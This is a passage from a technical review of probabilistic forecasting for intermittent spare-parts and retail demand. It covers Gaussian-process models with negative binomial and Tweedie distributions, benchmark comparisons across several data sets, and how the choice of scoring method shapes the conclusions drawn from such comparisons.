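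The choice of kernel matters most for the forecast. Under a random walk, the expected level stays at its latest value, and the uncertainty grows without limit. Under an RBF kernel, the expected level returns to *c*, and the variance never exceeds σ². The RBF model therefore forecasts a recovery for a part that is becoming obsolete, unless the fitted length scale is long.

### From past demand to future demand

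When demand isn't normal, the posterior for the curve has no formula. Damato and colleagues approximate it with a method from Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*. The method describes the curve explicitly at a limited number of dates, called inducing points, and uses the kernel to fill in the rest. A forecast involves five steps:

1. Give the values of the curve at the inducing points, *u*, a joint normal distribution *q* with adjustable means and covariances. Together with the kernel, this implies a normal distribution for the curve at every other date.
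2. Adjust *q* to maximise the expected log probability of past demand minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between *q*(*u*) and the prior for *u*. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term penalises moving away from the prior without support from the data.
3. Extend the curve to the future periods. All the distributions involved are normal, so there is an exact formula for the joint distribution of the future values.
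4. Draw one path of future values and apply the softplus function to each.
5. Draw demand for each period given its level. Repeat steps 4 and 5, which Damato and colleagues do 50,000 times.

The quantity in step 2 is a lower bound on the log probability of the data. The same optimisation also sets *c*, σ², ℓ, the locations of the inducing points and the parameters of the demand distribution.

Variational inference generally gives a different normal curve from the Laplace approximation, as the previous section's example of a single month without a sale shows.

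| Quantity | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation | Variational approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the log level | −1.14 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Variance of the log level | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Mean of the level | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Variance of the level | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The variational curve is closer to the exact posterior in all four rows because its fit depends on how well the whole range of plausible levels explains the data, not only the level at the peak.

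Step 3 is easiest to follow with a single inducing point at the latest month. Let *c* be 0, σ² be 1 and ℓ be six months, and suppose that *f* in the latest month has a posterior mean of −1 and a variance of 0.25. The correlation with the value *k* months later is r = exp(−k²/72). That later value has mean −r and variance

(1 − r²) + 0.25 r².

The first part is future movement of the curve, and the second is what remains of the uncertainty about the current level.

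| Months ahead | Mean of *f* | Standard deviation of *f* | Median level | 90% interval for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.61 |
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| 6 | −0.61 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.13 to 1.17 |
| 12 | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.16 to 1.70 |

The median level doubles within a year although no new sales have arrived, because the curve returns to its mean.

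Each draw in step 4 is a complete path of the latent level, so totals over a lead time include errors in the level that repeat across periods, which a plug-in forecast omits. Unlike in smoothing models, the path does not depend on the simulated demands, so a forecaster can also draw demand for all periods at once.

### The two demand distributions

In NegBinGP, the size parameter of the negative binomial is softplus(*f*). The second parameter, *p*, is constant over the whole series, so the variance is always 1/*p* times the mean. As in the negative binomial model of Snyder and his co-authors, one time-varying quantity determines both the chance of a sale and the likely amount.

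Unlike the negative binomial, the Tweedie distribution can have a second peak. With a power ρ between 1 and 2, it is the distribution of a total built up in two stages. A Poisson distribution with mean λ gives the number of orders, and each order is an independent draw from a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. These follow from the mean μ, the dispersion φ and the power ρ:

λ = μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ))

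α = (2 − ρ)/(ρ − 1)

β = 1 / (φ(ρ − 1) μ^(ρ−1))

Demand is zero only if no orders arrive, which happens with probability e^(−λ). The compound-Poisson model of Babai and colleagues has the same structure but uses geometric instead of gamma order sizes.

With a mean of 1, a power of 1.2 and φ = 2, there are on average 0.625 orders per period, averaging 1.6 units each, and 54% of periods have no demand. Raising φ to 4 halves the average number of orders and doubles their average size, and 73% of periods then have no demand.

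TweedieGP sets μ = softplus(*f*) and keeps φ and ρ constant for each series. A change in the level then mainly affects how often orders arrive. In the example with φ = 2, halving the mean reduces the number of orders by 43% and their average size by 13%. For most series, the fitted power ρ is between 1 and 1.4, so order size depends only weakly on the level. TWEES, the exponential smoothing model with a Tweedie distribution, is more flexible because its second smoothed process lets the frequency of sales change separately from the mean.

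The density of a positive amount is expensive to compute because the data do not show how many orders produced it. In the example with φ = 2, a demand of three units has a 44% chance of being one order, a 52% chance of being two and a 4% chance of being three. The density adds up all the possibilities:

p(y) = Σ e^(−λ) (λⁿ/n!) × Gamma(y; nα, β), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum has no closed form, so Damato and colleagues use a rule by Dunn and Smyth, which finds the largest term and works outwards in both directions until the terms are about 10¹⁶ times smaller. This usually takes fewer than ten terms, but the optimisation repeats the calculation at every step for every period with a sale. For their later work on *fable.intermittent*, they wrote a new implementation that evaluates the density about 15 times as fast, on average, as the existing R package.

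The distribution is continuous over positive amounts, so forecasts in whole units require rounding the simulated demands. A continuous distribution also lets the team divide each series by its median positive demand before fitting TweedieGP, which makes the optimisation easier. A count distribution does not allow this because the scaled values are no longer whole numbers.

### Results on five data sets

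The experiments used 39,752 series that were intermittent by the usual cut-off:

- M5: 29,003 series of daily sales at Walmart, with 1,941 days of history
- OnlineRetail: 2,023 series of daily sales at an online shop, with 333 days
- Auto: 1,227 monthly automotive series, with 18 months
- Carparts: 2,499 monthly series, with 45 months
- RAF: 5,000 monthly series of Royal Air Force spare parts, with 72 months

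The four competing methods were iETS, the Willemain bootstrap, empirical quantiles and ADIDA. Empirical quantiles use the distribution of past demand as the forecast. ADIDA forecasts total demand over longer periods and splits those totals back into the original periods, and conformal inference then derives the quantiles from past forecast errors. The study left out earlier Bayesian models because they had no public implementation.

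The table gives the quantile loss for all methods except ADIDA, relative to the loss of the empirical quantiles on the training data.

| Data set and quantile | Empirical quantiles | Bootstrap | iETS | NegBinGP | TweedieGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, 90% | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| M5, 95% | 1.39 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| M5, 99% | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.25 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| OnlineRetail, 90% | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.51 | 2.23 | 2.20 |
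| OnlineRetail, 95% | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| OnlineRetail, 99% | 3.02 | 2.98 | 4.36 | 3.22 | 2.98 |
| Auto, 90% | 1.48 | 1.65 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Auto, 95% | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.76 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| Auto, 99% | 4.32 | 2.57 | 3.28 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
| Carparts, 90% | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Carparts, 95% | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Carparts, 99% | 1.86 | 1.99 | 3.04 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
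| RAF, 90% | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| RAF, 95% | 1.24 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| RAF, 99% | 2.12 | 2.21 | 3.89 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

TweedieGP had the lowest loss, or tied for it, in 11 of the 15 rows. ADIDA was not the best in any row, and its loss at the 99% quantile of Auto was 7.51. The gains are in the upper quantiles, since the mean forecasts of iETS and the two Gaussian-process models were about equally accurate.

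On the Air Force parts, empirical quantiles did about as well as the new models. The median series has only about seven months with sales in six years, too few to show whether the level has moved. Damato and colleagues see the tie as a sign that a Gaussian process can behave like a static model when one is appropriate. Empirical quantiles do poorly when the history is short. With the 18 months of data in Auto, the empirical 99% quantile is essentially the largest demand so far, and its loss was 4.32, compared with 2.56 for TweedieGP.

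On Auto, only TweedieGP's coverage came close to the target at every quantile above the median. On M5, TweedieGP and the empirical quantiles had accurate coverage above the 80% level.

### Inducing points and running time

An exact Gaussian process takes computing time proportional to *T*³, where *T* is the number of periods, because every period has a covariance with every other. With *m* inducing points, the time is proportional to *T* × *m*². Damato and colleagues use at most 200 points, which cuts the computing time for an M5 series by a factor of (1,941/200)², or about 94. They choose the points' starting locations at random, favoring recent dates because these matter more for the forecast. Series of up to 200 periods get one inducing point per period, which doesn't reduce the computing time, but these series are quick to process anyway.

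The average time to fit and forecast one series on a laptop, in seconds, was:

| Data set | iETS | NegBinGP | TweedieGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 2.12 |
| OnlineRetail | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Auto | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Carparts | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| RAF | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

A company with 50,000 monthly spare-parts series could forecast all of them with TweedieGP in about four hours on one such laptop. For a retailer with 100 million daily series as long as those in M5, forecasting each series once would take about 2,450 processor-days, or 59 hours on a thousand processors, which is too slow for daily forecasts.

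Switching to a Matérn kernel might make inducing points unnecessary. *Recursive Entropic Variational Inference for Nonlinear State-Space Models* (2025) notes that with this kernel, a Kalman smoother can do the calculations in time proportional to *T*. Nickisch and colleagues show how to combine this with variational inference and other approximations for data that are not normally distributed. For a long daily series, the switch would remove one of the approximations in TweedieGP but make the curve less smooth.

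### Where the gain comes from

The experiments do not isolate the effect of state uncertainty, because NegBinGP and TweedieGP differ from iETS in the demand distribution and in how the level changes over time, as well as in keeping a posterior for the level.

Some results suggest that state uncertainty is not the main reason for the gap. Empirical quantiles ignore estimation error, yet at the 99% level they had a lower loss than iETS on four of the five data sets, so the weakness of iETS in the upper tail must have other causes too. On M5, the 95% quantile from iETS had the correct coverage, so it was not too low overall, but its loss was still 38% higher than TweedieGP's. TweedieGP's advantage there came from setting high quantiles for the right items and days. A posterior for the level may help with this, but so may a better estimate of the level or a better-shaped distribution.

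The gap also depends on the software. When Damato and colleagues re-tested the models in 2026 with a newer version of the iETS package, iETS's loss at the 99% quantile of the Air Force data fell from 3.89 to 2.61, while TweedieGP's hardly changed. On M5, iETS's loss fell from 2.25 to 1.39, though the re-test used a slightly different selection of series. The re-test also included a negative binomial model by Sarlo, Fernandes and Borenstein that keeps only a point estimate of its level. This model matched TweedieGP at the 95% and 99% quantiles on Carparts but did much worse on M5.

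The 2025 paper's ablation study changed one part of TweedieGP at a time. It varied the demand distribution and the scaling but always kept the posterior for the level. One variant used the Tweedie loss, a popular shortcut that leaves out the infinite sum and fixes φ at 1. This shortcut shortens the upper tail, and it raised the loss at the 99% quantile from 1.16 to 1.37 on M5 and from 2.98 to 3.42 on OnlineRetail. It made almost no difference on the two automotive datasets.

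Leaving out the scaling hurt the forecasts as much on several data sets. Without it, TweedieGP's loss at the 99% quantile rose from 2.09 to 2.43 on the Air Force parts, because numerical problems kept the level from rising far enough. The unscaled version was no better than NegBinGP at this quantile on any data set, and clearly worse on four. TweedieGP's advantage over NegBinGP therefore depends on the scaling, which only a continuous distribution allows, as well as on the shape of its tail.

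A simple, direct test would be to fit TweedieGP, replace the sampled paths with the posterior mean of *f*, and compare the two sets of quantiles. Comparing TweedieGP with TWEES would also help because both use the Tweedie distribution, but the *fable.intermittent* benchmark has no Gaussian process among its eleven methods. Either comparison should score totals over a lead time, because scoring each period separately, as the 2025 experiments did, misses the error in the level that repeats across periods.

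TweedieGP also leaves out parameter uncertainty. Each series has a single estimate of *c*, σ², ℓ, φ and ρ, and the forecast treats all five as known. In the example with one inducing point, shortening the length scale from six months to three raises the median level six months ahead from 0.44 to 0.63, and lengthening it to twelve lowers the median to 0.35. Eighteen months of sparse demand are rarely enough to distinguish these length scales.

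## What forecast comparisons show

In theory, a forecast that accounts for uncertainty about the demand level should give better upper quantiles than one that treats the level as known. Comparisons published up to late 2026 offer little direct support for this, partly because most of them score forecasts one period at a time, where this uncertainty matters least.

### Eleven methods on four data sets

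The most informative comparison accompanies the R package *fable.intermittent*, released in 2026. Before then, code for many of these methods was scattered across programming languages or not public. The package extends *fable*, a general forecasting framework, so a user can fit all the methods to a collection of series in a few lines of code.

In September 2026, Damato and colleagues compared their TWEES model with ten methods from the literature. Of the ten, only the two models by Harvey and Fernandes keep a posterior for the level. Two others are smoothing models by Snyder and his co-authors. Two static methods treat every period as a draw from one unchanging distribution. One uses the record of past demand, and the other uses the best of five fitted distributions. Two more are bootstrap methods, one by Willemain and one by Zhou and Viswanathan that resamples demand sizes and intervals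 separately. The last two are autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models with normal forecast distributions.

The data are 3,000 monthly series of automotive parts (Auto), 5,000 of Royal Air Force parts (RAF), and daily sales of 118 pasta products (Pasta) and 280 Walmart items (TinyM5). Each method forecast two consecutive test windows, which each lasted 6 months for Auto, 12 months for RAF, and 28 days for Pasta and TinyM5. This left only 12 or 18 months of Auto data for fitting, depending on the window. The table gives each method's quantile loss divided by the error of a naive forecast, and lower is better.

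| Method | Auto 97.5% | Auto 99.5% | Pasta 97.5% | Pasta 99.5% | RAF 97.5% | RAF 99.5% | TinyM5 97.5% | TinyM5 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-Poisson (Bayesian) | 0.144 | 0.055 | 0.207 | 0.085 | 0.472 | 0.375 | 0.364 | 0.184 |
| Beta-negative binomial (Bayesian) | 0.117 | 0.041 | 0.158 | 0.066 | 0.417 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.143 |
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.117 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.407 | 0.215 | 0.264 | 0.101 |
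| TWEES | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.136 | 0.053 | 0.406 | 0.221 | 0.239 | 0.084 |
| Hurdle-shifted Poisson smoothing | 0.150 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.091 | 0.396 | 0.241 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Static, past demand | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.052 | 0.400 | 0.234 | 0.276 | 0.078 |
| Static, fitted | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.398 | 0.221 | 0.284 | 0.079 |
| Willemain bootstrap | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.054 | 0.415 | 0.209 | 0.271 | 0.082 |
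| Zhou-Viswanathan bootstrap | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.147 | 0.052 | 0.492 | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.071 |
| Markov walk (ARMA) | 0.134 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.061 | 0.429 | 0.309 | 0.351 | 0.207 |
| Non-negative ARMA | 0.146 | 0.066 | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.429 | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.200 |

Damato and colleagues name TWEES and negative binomial smoothing as the most consistent methods across all scores, including the lower quantiles. Both methods fix the level at a point estimate. The loss for TWEES is within 18% of the lowest in every column, and the loss for negative binomial smoothing is within 13%, except at the 99.5% quantile on TinyM5, where it is 42% above the lowest. The Willemain bootstrap is just as consistent at these two quantiles, but at the three lower ones it ranked sixth or worse on every data set except RAF.

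### Separating the distribution from the posterior

The gamma-Poisson model ranks last or second to last in five of the eight columns, which Damato and colleagues attribute to its thin, nearly Poisson tail. Its mean forecasts also rank poorly, last on Pasta and tenth on Auto, probably because one discount factor has to fit both the overdispersion and the movement of the level.

Hurdle-shifted Poisson smoothing has no posterior, but its forecasts have the same thin tail. It has the lowest loss on RAF at the 97.5% quantile, but the highest on Pasta at the 99.5% quantile. Its occurrence model works well, but the method has to estimate demand sizes from the few periods with a sale, and its Poisson distribution then gives large sizes too little probability.

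Two comparisons in the table come closest to separating the effects. The first replaces the Poisson with a negative binomial while keeping a posterior for the level. The second replaces a fixed level with a posterior while keeping the negative binomial.

| Change | Quantile | Auto | Pasta | RAF | TinyM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-Poisson to beta-negative binomial | 97.5% | −19% | −24% | −12% | −21% |
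| | 99.5% | −25% | −22% | −40% | −22% |
| Negative binomial smoothing to beta-negative binomial | 97.5% | 0% | +17% | +2% | +9% |
| | 99.5% | −9% | +29% | +5% | +42% |

A more flexible demand distribution reduced the loss in every case. Adding a posterior reduced it only at the 99.5% quantile on the Auto dataset. Both comparisons are confounded, because the beta-negative binomial also has a separate parameter for overdispersion, and the smoothing model can pull its level back towards a long-run average.

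The success on Auto fits the theory, because the level is most uncertain when histories are short. The shape of the tail may matter as much. For large *k*, the chance that beta-negative binomial demand exceeds *k* falls roughly as *k* to the power −*a*, where *a* settles at 1 + ων/(1 − ω). With a discount factor ω of 0.8 and a size parameter ν of 0.5, *a* is 3, so doubling *k* divides the chance by only about eight. An ordinary negative binomial tail eventually falls much faster. Few series with 12 or 18 months of data already contain a demand as large as the largest one to come, and a heavy tail allows for these larger demands.

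The same features may make the model's forecasts worse on the retail data. Its level wanders without any pull towards an average, so uncertainty keeps growing over the 28 days. Compared with negative binomial smoothing, its loss at the 99.5% quantile is 9% lower with a six-period horizon, 5% higher with twelve periods, and 29% and 42% higher in the two comparisons with 28. The data sets also differ in other ways, and without coverage figures the scores can't show whether the model's quantiles were too high or too low. Its median forecasts on TinyM5 were the best of all eleven methods, so its weakness there is in the upper tail.

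Even the package's Bayesian models treat five parameters (three for the gamma-Poisson) as known, sometimes after only a year of data.

### Why static distributions do well

Static methods ignore both movement in the level and error in its estimate, yet they are hard to beat on the Auto and RAF datasets. On Auto, the fitted static distribution had the lowest or tied-lowest loss at the three lower quantiles. On RAF, its loss was within 1% of the best method's at the 97.5% quantile. Averaging the whole history works well when the level barely moves or the data are too sparse to show its movement.

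Forecasting directly from past demand again did badly on the short histories in Auto. Its loss at the 99.5% quantile was nearly twice that of the fitted distribution, which can extend beyond the largest demand seen so far. With 1,800 days of pasta sales, the two methods' losses were almost equal.

The level matters more on TinyM5. TWEES had a 16% lower loss than the fitted static distribution at the 97.5% quantile, but the static methods and bootstraps did best at the 99.5% quantile. Very high quantiles depend on rare large sales, and nearly 1,900 days of history contain enough of these to estimate those quantiles without modeling the level.

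### Neural networks trained on many series

All eleven methods are local, meaning that they fit separate parameters to each series, whereas a global model fits one set to all the series. In January 2026, Damato and colleagues published a comparison of probabilistic local and global models on five intermittent data sets with more than 40,000 series. The global models were six neural networks and a method based on decision trees. Because results depend on random starting values, the team trained each global model ten times with each demand distribution.

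TiDE, a fairly small network that forecasts all future periods at once from recent demand, did best overall. It generally beat the local models at the 80% to 95% quantiles. At the 99% quantile, TweedieGP, the Gaussian-process model with a posterior for the level, was competitive with TiDE but not better. RAF was again the exception, with past demand giving the best 80% and 90% quantiles. TweedieGP also took about ten times as long to run as TiDE.

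Larger networks need more computation and forecast worse. Part of the gap in forecast quality may come from sampling, because the team simulated only 200 paths for these networks, compared with 10,000 draws for TiDE. With 200 paths, the 99% quantile depends on the two or three largest values.

This study also isolates the effect of the demand distribution. Replacing TiDE's negative binomial distribution with a Tweedie reduced the scaled loss at the 99% quantile by 0.13 on the M5 retail data, by 0.97 on a sparse online-retail set, and by 0.23 or 0.24 on the other three datasets. These reductions equal 9 to 16% of TweedieGP's loss on the same data. At the 80% to 95% quantiles, the change reduced the loss in some cases and increased it in others.

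None of these networks has a latent state with a posterior, but they can still learn the effect of state uncertainty because they are trained to predict what actually followed each history. In the earlier example, parts had a mean demand of either 0.1 or 0.5 units a month. Across many such parts, split equally between the two kinds, demand is two or more units in 1.5% of the months that follow five months without a sale. A flexible network trained on enough of these parts would learn that frequency, which matches the Bayesian predictive distribution rather than the plug-in figure of 1.0%. The mix of items in the training data then acts as the prior. The network's parameters are still point estimates, and no single forecast accounts for the differences between the ten training runs.

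### Joint paths and pretrained models

A forecast of total demand over a lead time can be too narrow even when the forecast for each month is correct. TiDE outputs a separate distribution for each future period, with no link between them. For the part that sold three units in twelve months, suppose that a network gives the correct Bayesian forecast for each of the next six months. Adding independent draws from these forecasts gives a total with a variance of 1.63 instead of the correct 2.25, and a 99% quantile of 5 units, the same as in the plug-in forecast, instead of 6. Each monthly forecast includes uncertainty about the level, but drawing the months independently lets errors in the level cancel between them.

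Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that infinitely many joint distributions share the same single-period distributions. Forecasting a total over several periods therefore requires simulated joint paths or an explicit assumption about dependence between periods. They also surveyed foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections of series and forecast new ones without refitting. Two-thirds of these models produced only point forecasts or a separate parametric distribution for each period. Others produced a fixed list of quantiles. If that list runs from 10% to 90%, a stock manager who needs the 99% quantile has to extrapolate.

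*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists three pretrained models that had a lower quantile loss than every statistical or neural baseline on GIFT-Eval, a widely used general benchmark. However, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) report in *When, Not How Much* that only 24% of the forecast windows in GIFT-Eval contain at least 40% zeros. If the training data are similar, the models' implied prior comes mostly from items that sell steadily.

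Schoess and von Wangenheim tested twelve pretrained models on five sparse data sets. They used the forecasts to rank the next 64 days or hours by how likely each was to have demand, and scored the ranking from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. The models' point forecasts beat simple references, such as a weekly profile of past sales, by at most 0.031. Seven of the models use the median as their point forecast, which is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%, so days with a 1% chance and a 49% chance get the same forecast. Averaging the predicted quantiles instead improved the ranking for most of these models, so their distributions contain information that the median discards. The researchers tested only predictions of when sales occur and did not evaluate the upper quantiles.

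### Forecast accuracy and stock service

Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 forecasting methods on data from a spare-parts contractor. They replayed 20,330 real orders for 3,828 parts, with a six-month lead time and monthly reviews. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was available. The accuracy score used the absolute error in forecasting total demand over six months, relative to a three-month average.

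More accurate methods tended to give worse service. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.56, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26.

| Method | Relative error | Orders filled | Stock relative to naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small (pretrained) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive forecast | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
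| Teunter-Syntetos-Babai | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Chin and colleagues trace the result to the direction of forecast bias. Over a year, in a sample of 500 parts, Croston's forecasts exceeded demand by 8.9 units per part, while TimesFM's fell short by 8.3. Absolute error favours low forecasts because the median minimises it, and the median of sparse demand usually lies below the mean. The stock rule then uses this low forecast as the mean.

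The share of orders filled evidently depends on which parts are in stock, as well as on how much stock is held. Croston's method and Moirai have similar errors and stock levels, but the stock held under Croston's method fills 86% of orders, compared with 72% under Moirai.

The stock rule probably strengthens the pattern. It follows the textbook shortcut of setting safety stock in proportion to the square root of the lead time plus the review period, which ignores errors in the estimated level that repeat every month. Forecasts that are too high make up for some of the missing safety stock. Replacing the rule with a quantile of each method's own lead-time distribution did not remove the conflict, and the correlation on a measure of service for individual parts strengthened from −0.59 to −0.70. Choosing the most economical safety factor for each method weakened the order-level correlation to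 −0.28, which is no longer statistically significant.

The conflict also depends on the data. For individual items, the correlation was −0.17 on a sample of the Air Force data and +0.36 on monthly Walmart sales, where zeros are rarer.

The study shows that point accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between forecasting methods. None of its 38 methods is a Bayesian count model, however, so it does not test whether including uncertainty about the latent state in forecasts would improve service. Unlike a predictive distribution, which adds stock where the demand level is uncertain, a deliberate upward bias adds stock even where demand is well known.

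### Averages, ranks and rare large demands

Changing the error measure can reverse a ranking even among point forecasts. In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, Kislinskii and Hameed (2026) tested the decision-tree method CatBoost on the Air Force parts. Over twelve months, it had the lowest absolute error of seven methods but the second-highest squared error. They attribute the difference to occasional very large errors, which squaring magnifies.

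For upper quantiles, the way researchers combine scores from different series also matters. Some average the scaled losses, while others rank the methods on each series and average the ranks, which avoids choosing a scale. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging ranks can favour forecasts that are too narrow.

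A simulation of 100,000 test sets from a standard normal distribution compared the true distribution with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small. Omitting uncertainty about the level narrows the six-month forecast for the part with three sales by a similar amount, 18%. In the simulation, the narrower distribution scored better at the 99% quantile in 91% of tests with four observations, 58% of those with 28 and 37% of those with 100, but its average loss was higher at every test length.

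The narrow forecast's upper quantile is lower, so it scores better whenever no observation exceeds that quantile. With four observations, this happens about nine times in ten. When a large value arrives, the narrow forecast loses by much more than it wins by otherwise, but ranks don't reflect the size of the loss. The same problem affects median scores and the percentage of series on which a method wins.

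Real data gave the same pattern. Corani and colleagues compared a Poisson with a negative binomial distribution on the M5, Auto and RAF datasets. The negative binomial always had the lower average loss at the 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles, but the Poisson ranked better on Auto and RAF at every test length. On M5, the negative binomial overtook the Poisson in rank at the 97.5% quantile once the test was long enough, but 28 days were too few for this to happen at the 99.5% quantile. A comparison based on ranks would therefore tend to favour plug-in forecasts over wider Bayesian ones, even if the Bayesian forecasts were correct.

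The *fable.intermittent* benchmark avoids this bias by using averages, but a few large demands can dominate an average. The two Pasta windows contain 6,608 daily observations, of which at most about 33 should exceed a perfect 99.5% quantile forecast, compared with about 600 on RAF. Small differences on Pasta, such as 0.050 against 0.053, therefore deserve little weight.

Averaging errors across series also requires scaling them. Dividing by the error of a naive forecast can give the sparsest series too much influence, since that error is tiny for an item that hardly ever sells. In the tests by Corani and colleagues, three different scales led to the same choice between the Poisson and negative binomial distributions.

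### Single periods and lead-time totals

The 2026 benchmark and the study of local and global models both score each future period separately, which hides most of the effect of state uncertainty. For the part with three sales in twelve months, the plug-in and Bayesian forecasts for a single month both have 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles of 2 units, so they would score the same at these quantiles.

A few studies test totals, but none isolates the effect of state uncertainty. The car-parts study by Snyder and his co-authors and Amazon's tests both changed the demand distribution along with the treatment of the level, and the Bayesian models of Babai and his co-authors assume a constant level. Boylan and Babai (2022) estimated the whole distribution of lead-time demand and, according to Damato and colleagues, found that a well-chosen parametric distribution was as accurate as a bootstrap for slow-moving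 items, particularly with short histories. Their comparison included only static methods.

Bai and Chu came closest to a direct test by replacing point estimates with a full posterior, but they scored forecasts of single periods. None of these studies scores forecasts of total lead-time demand from the same model with and without a posterior for its level.
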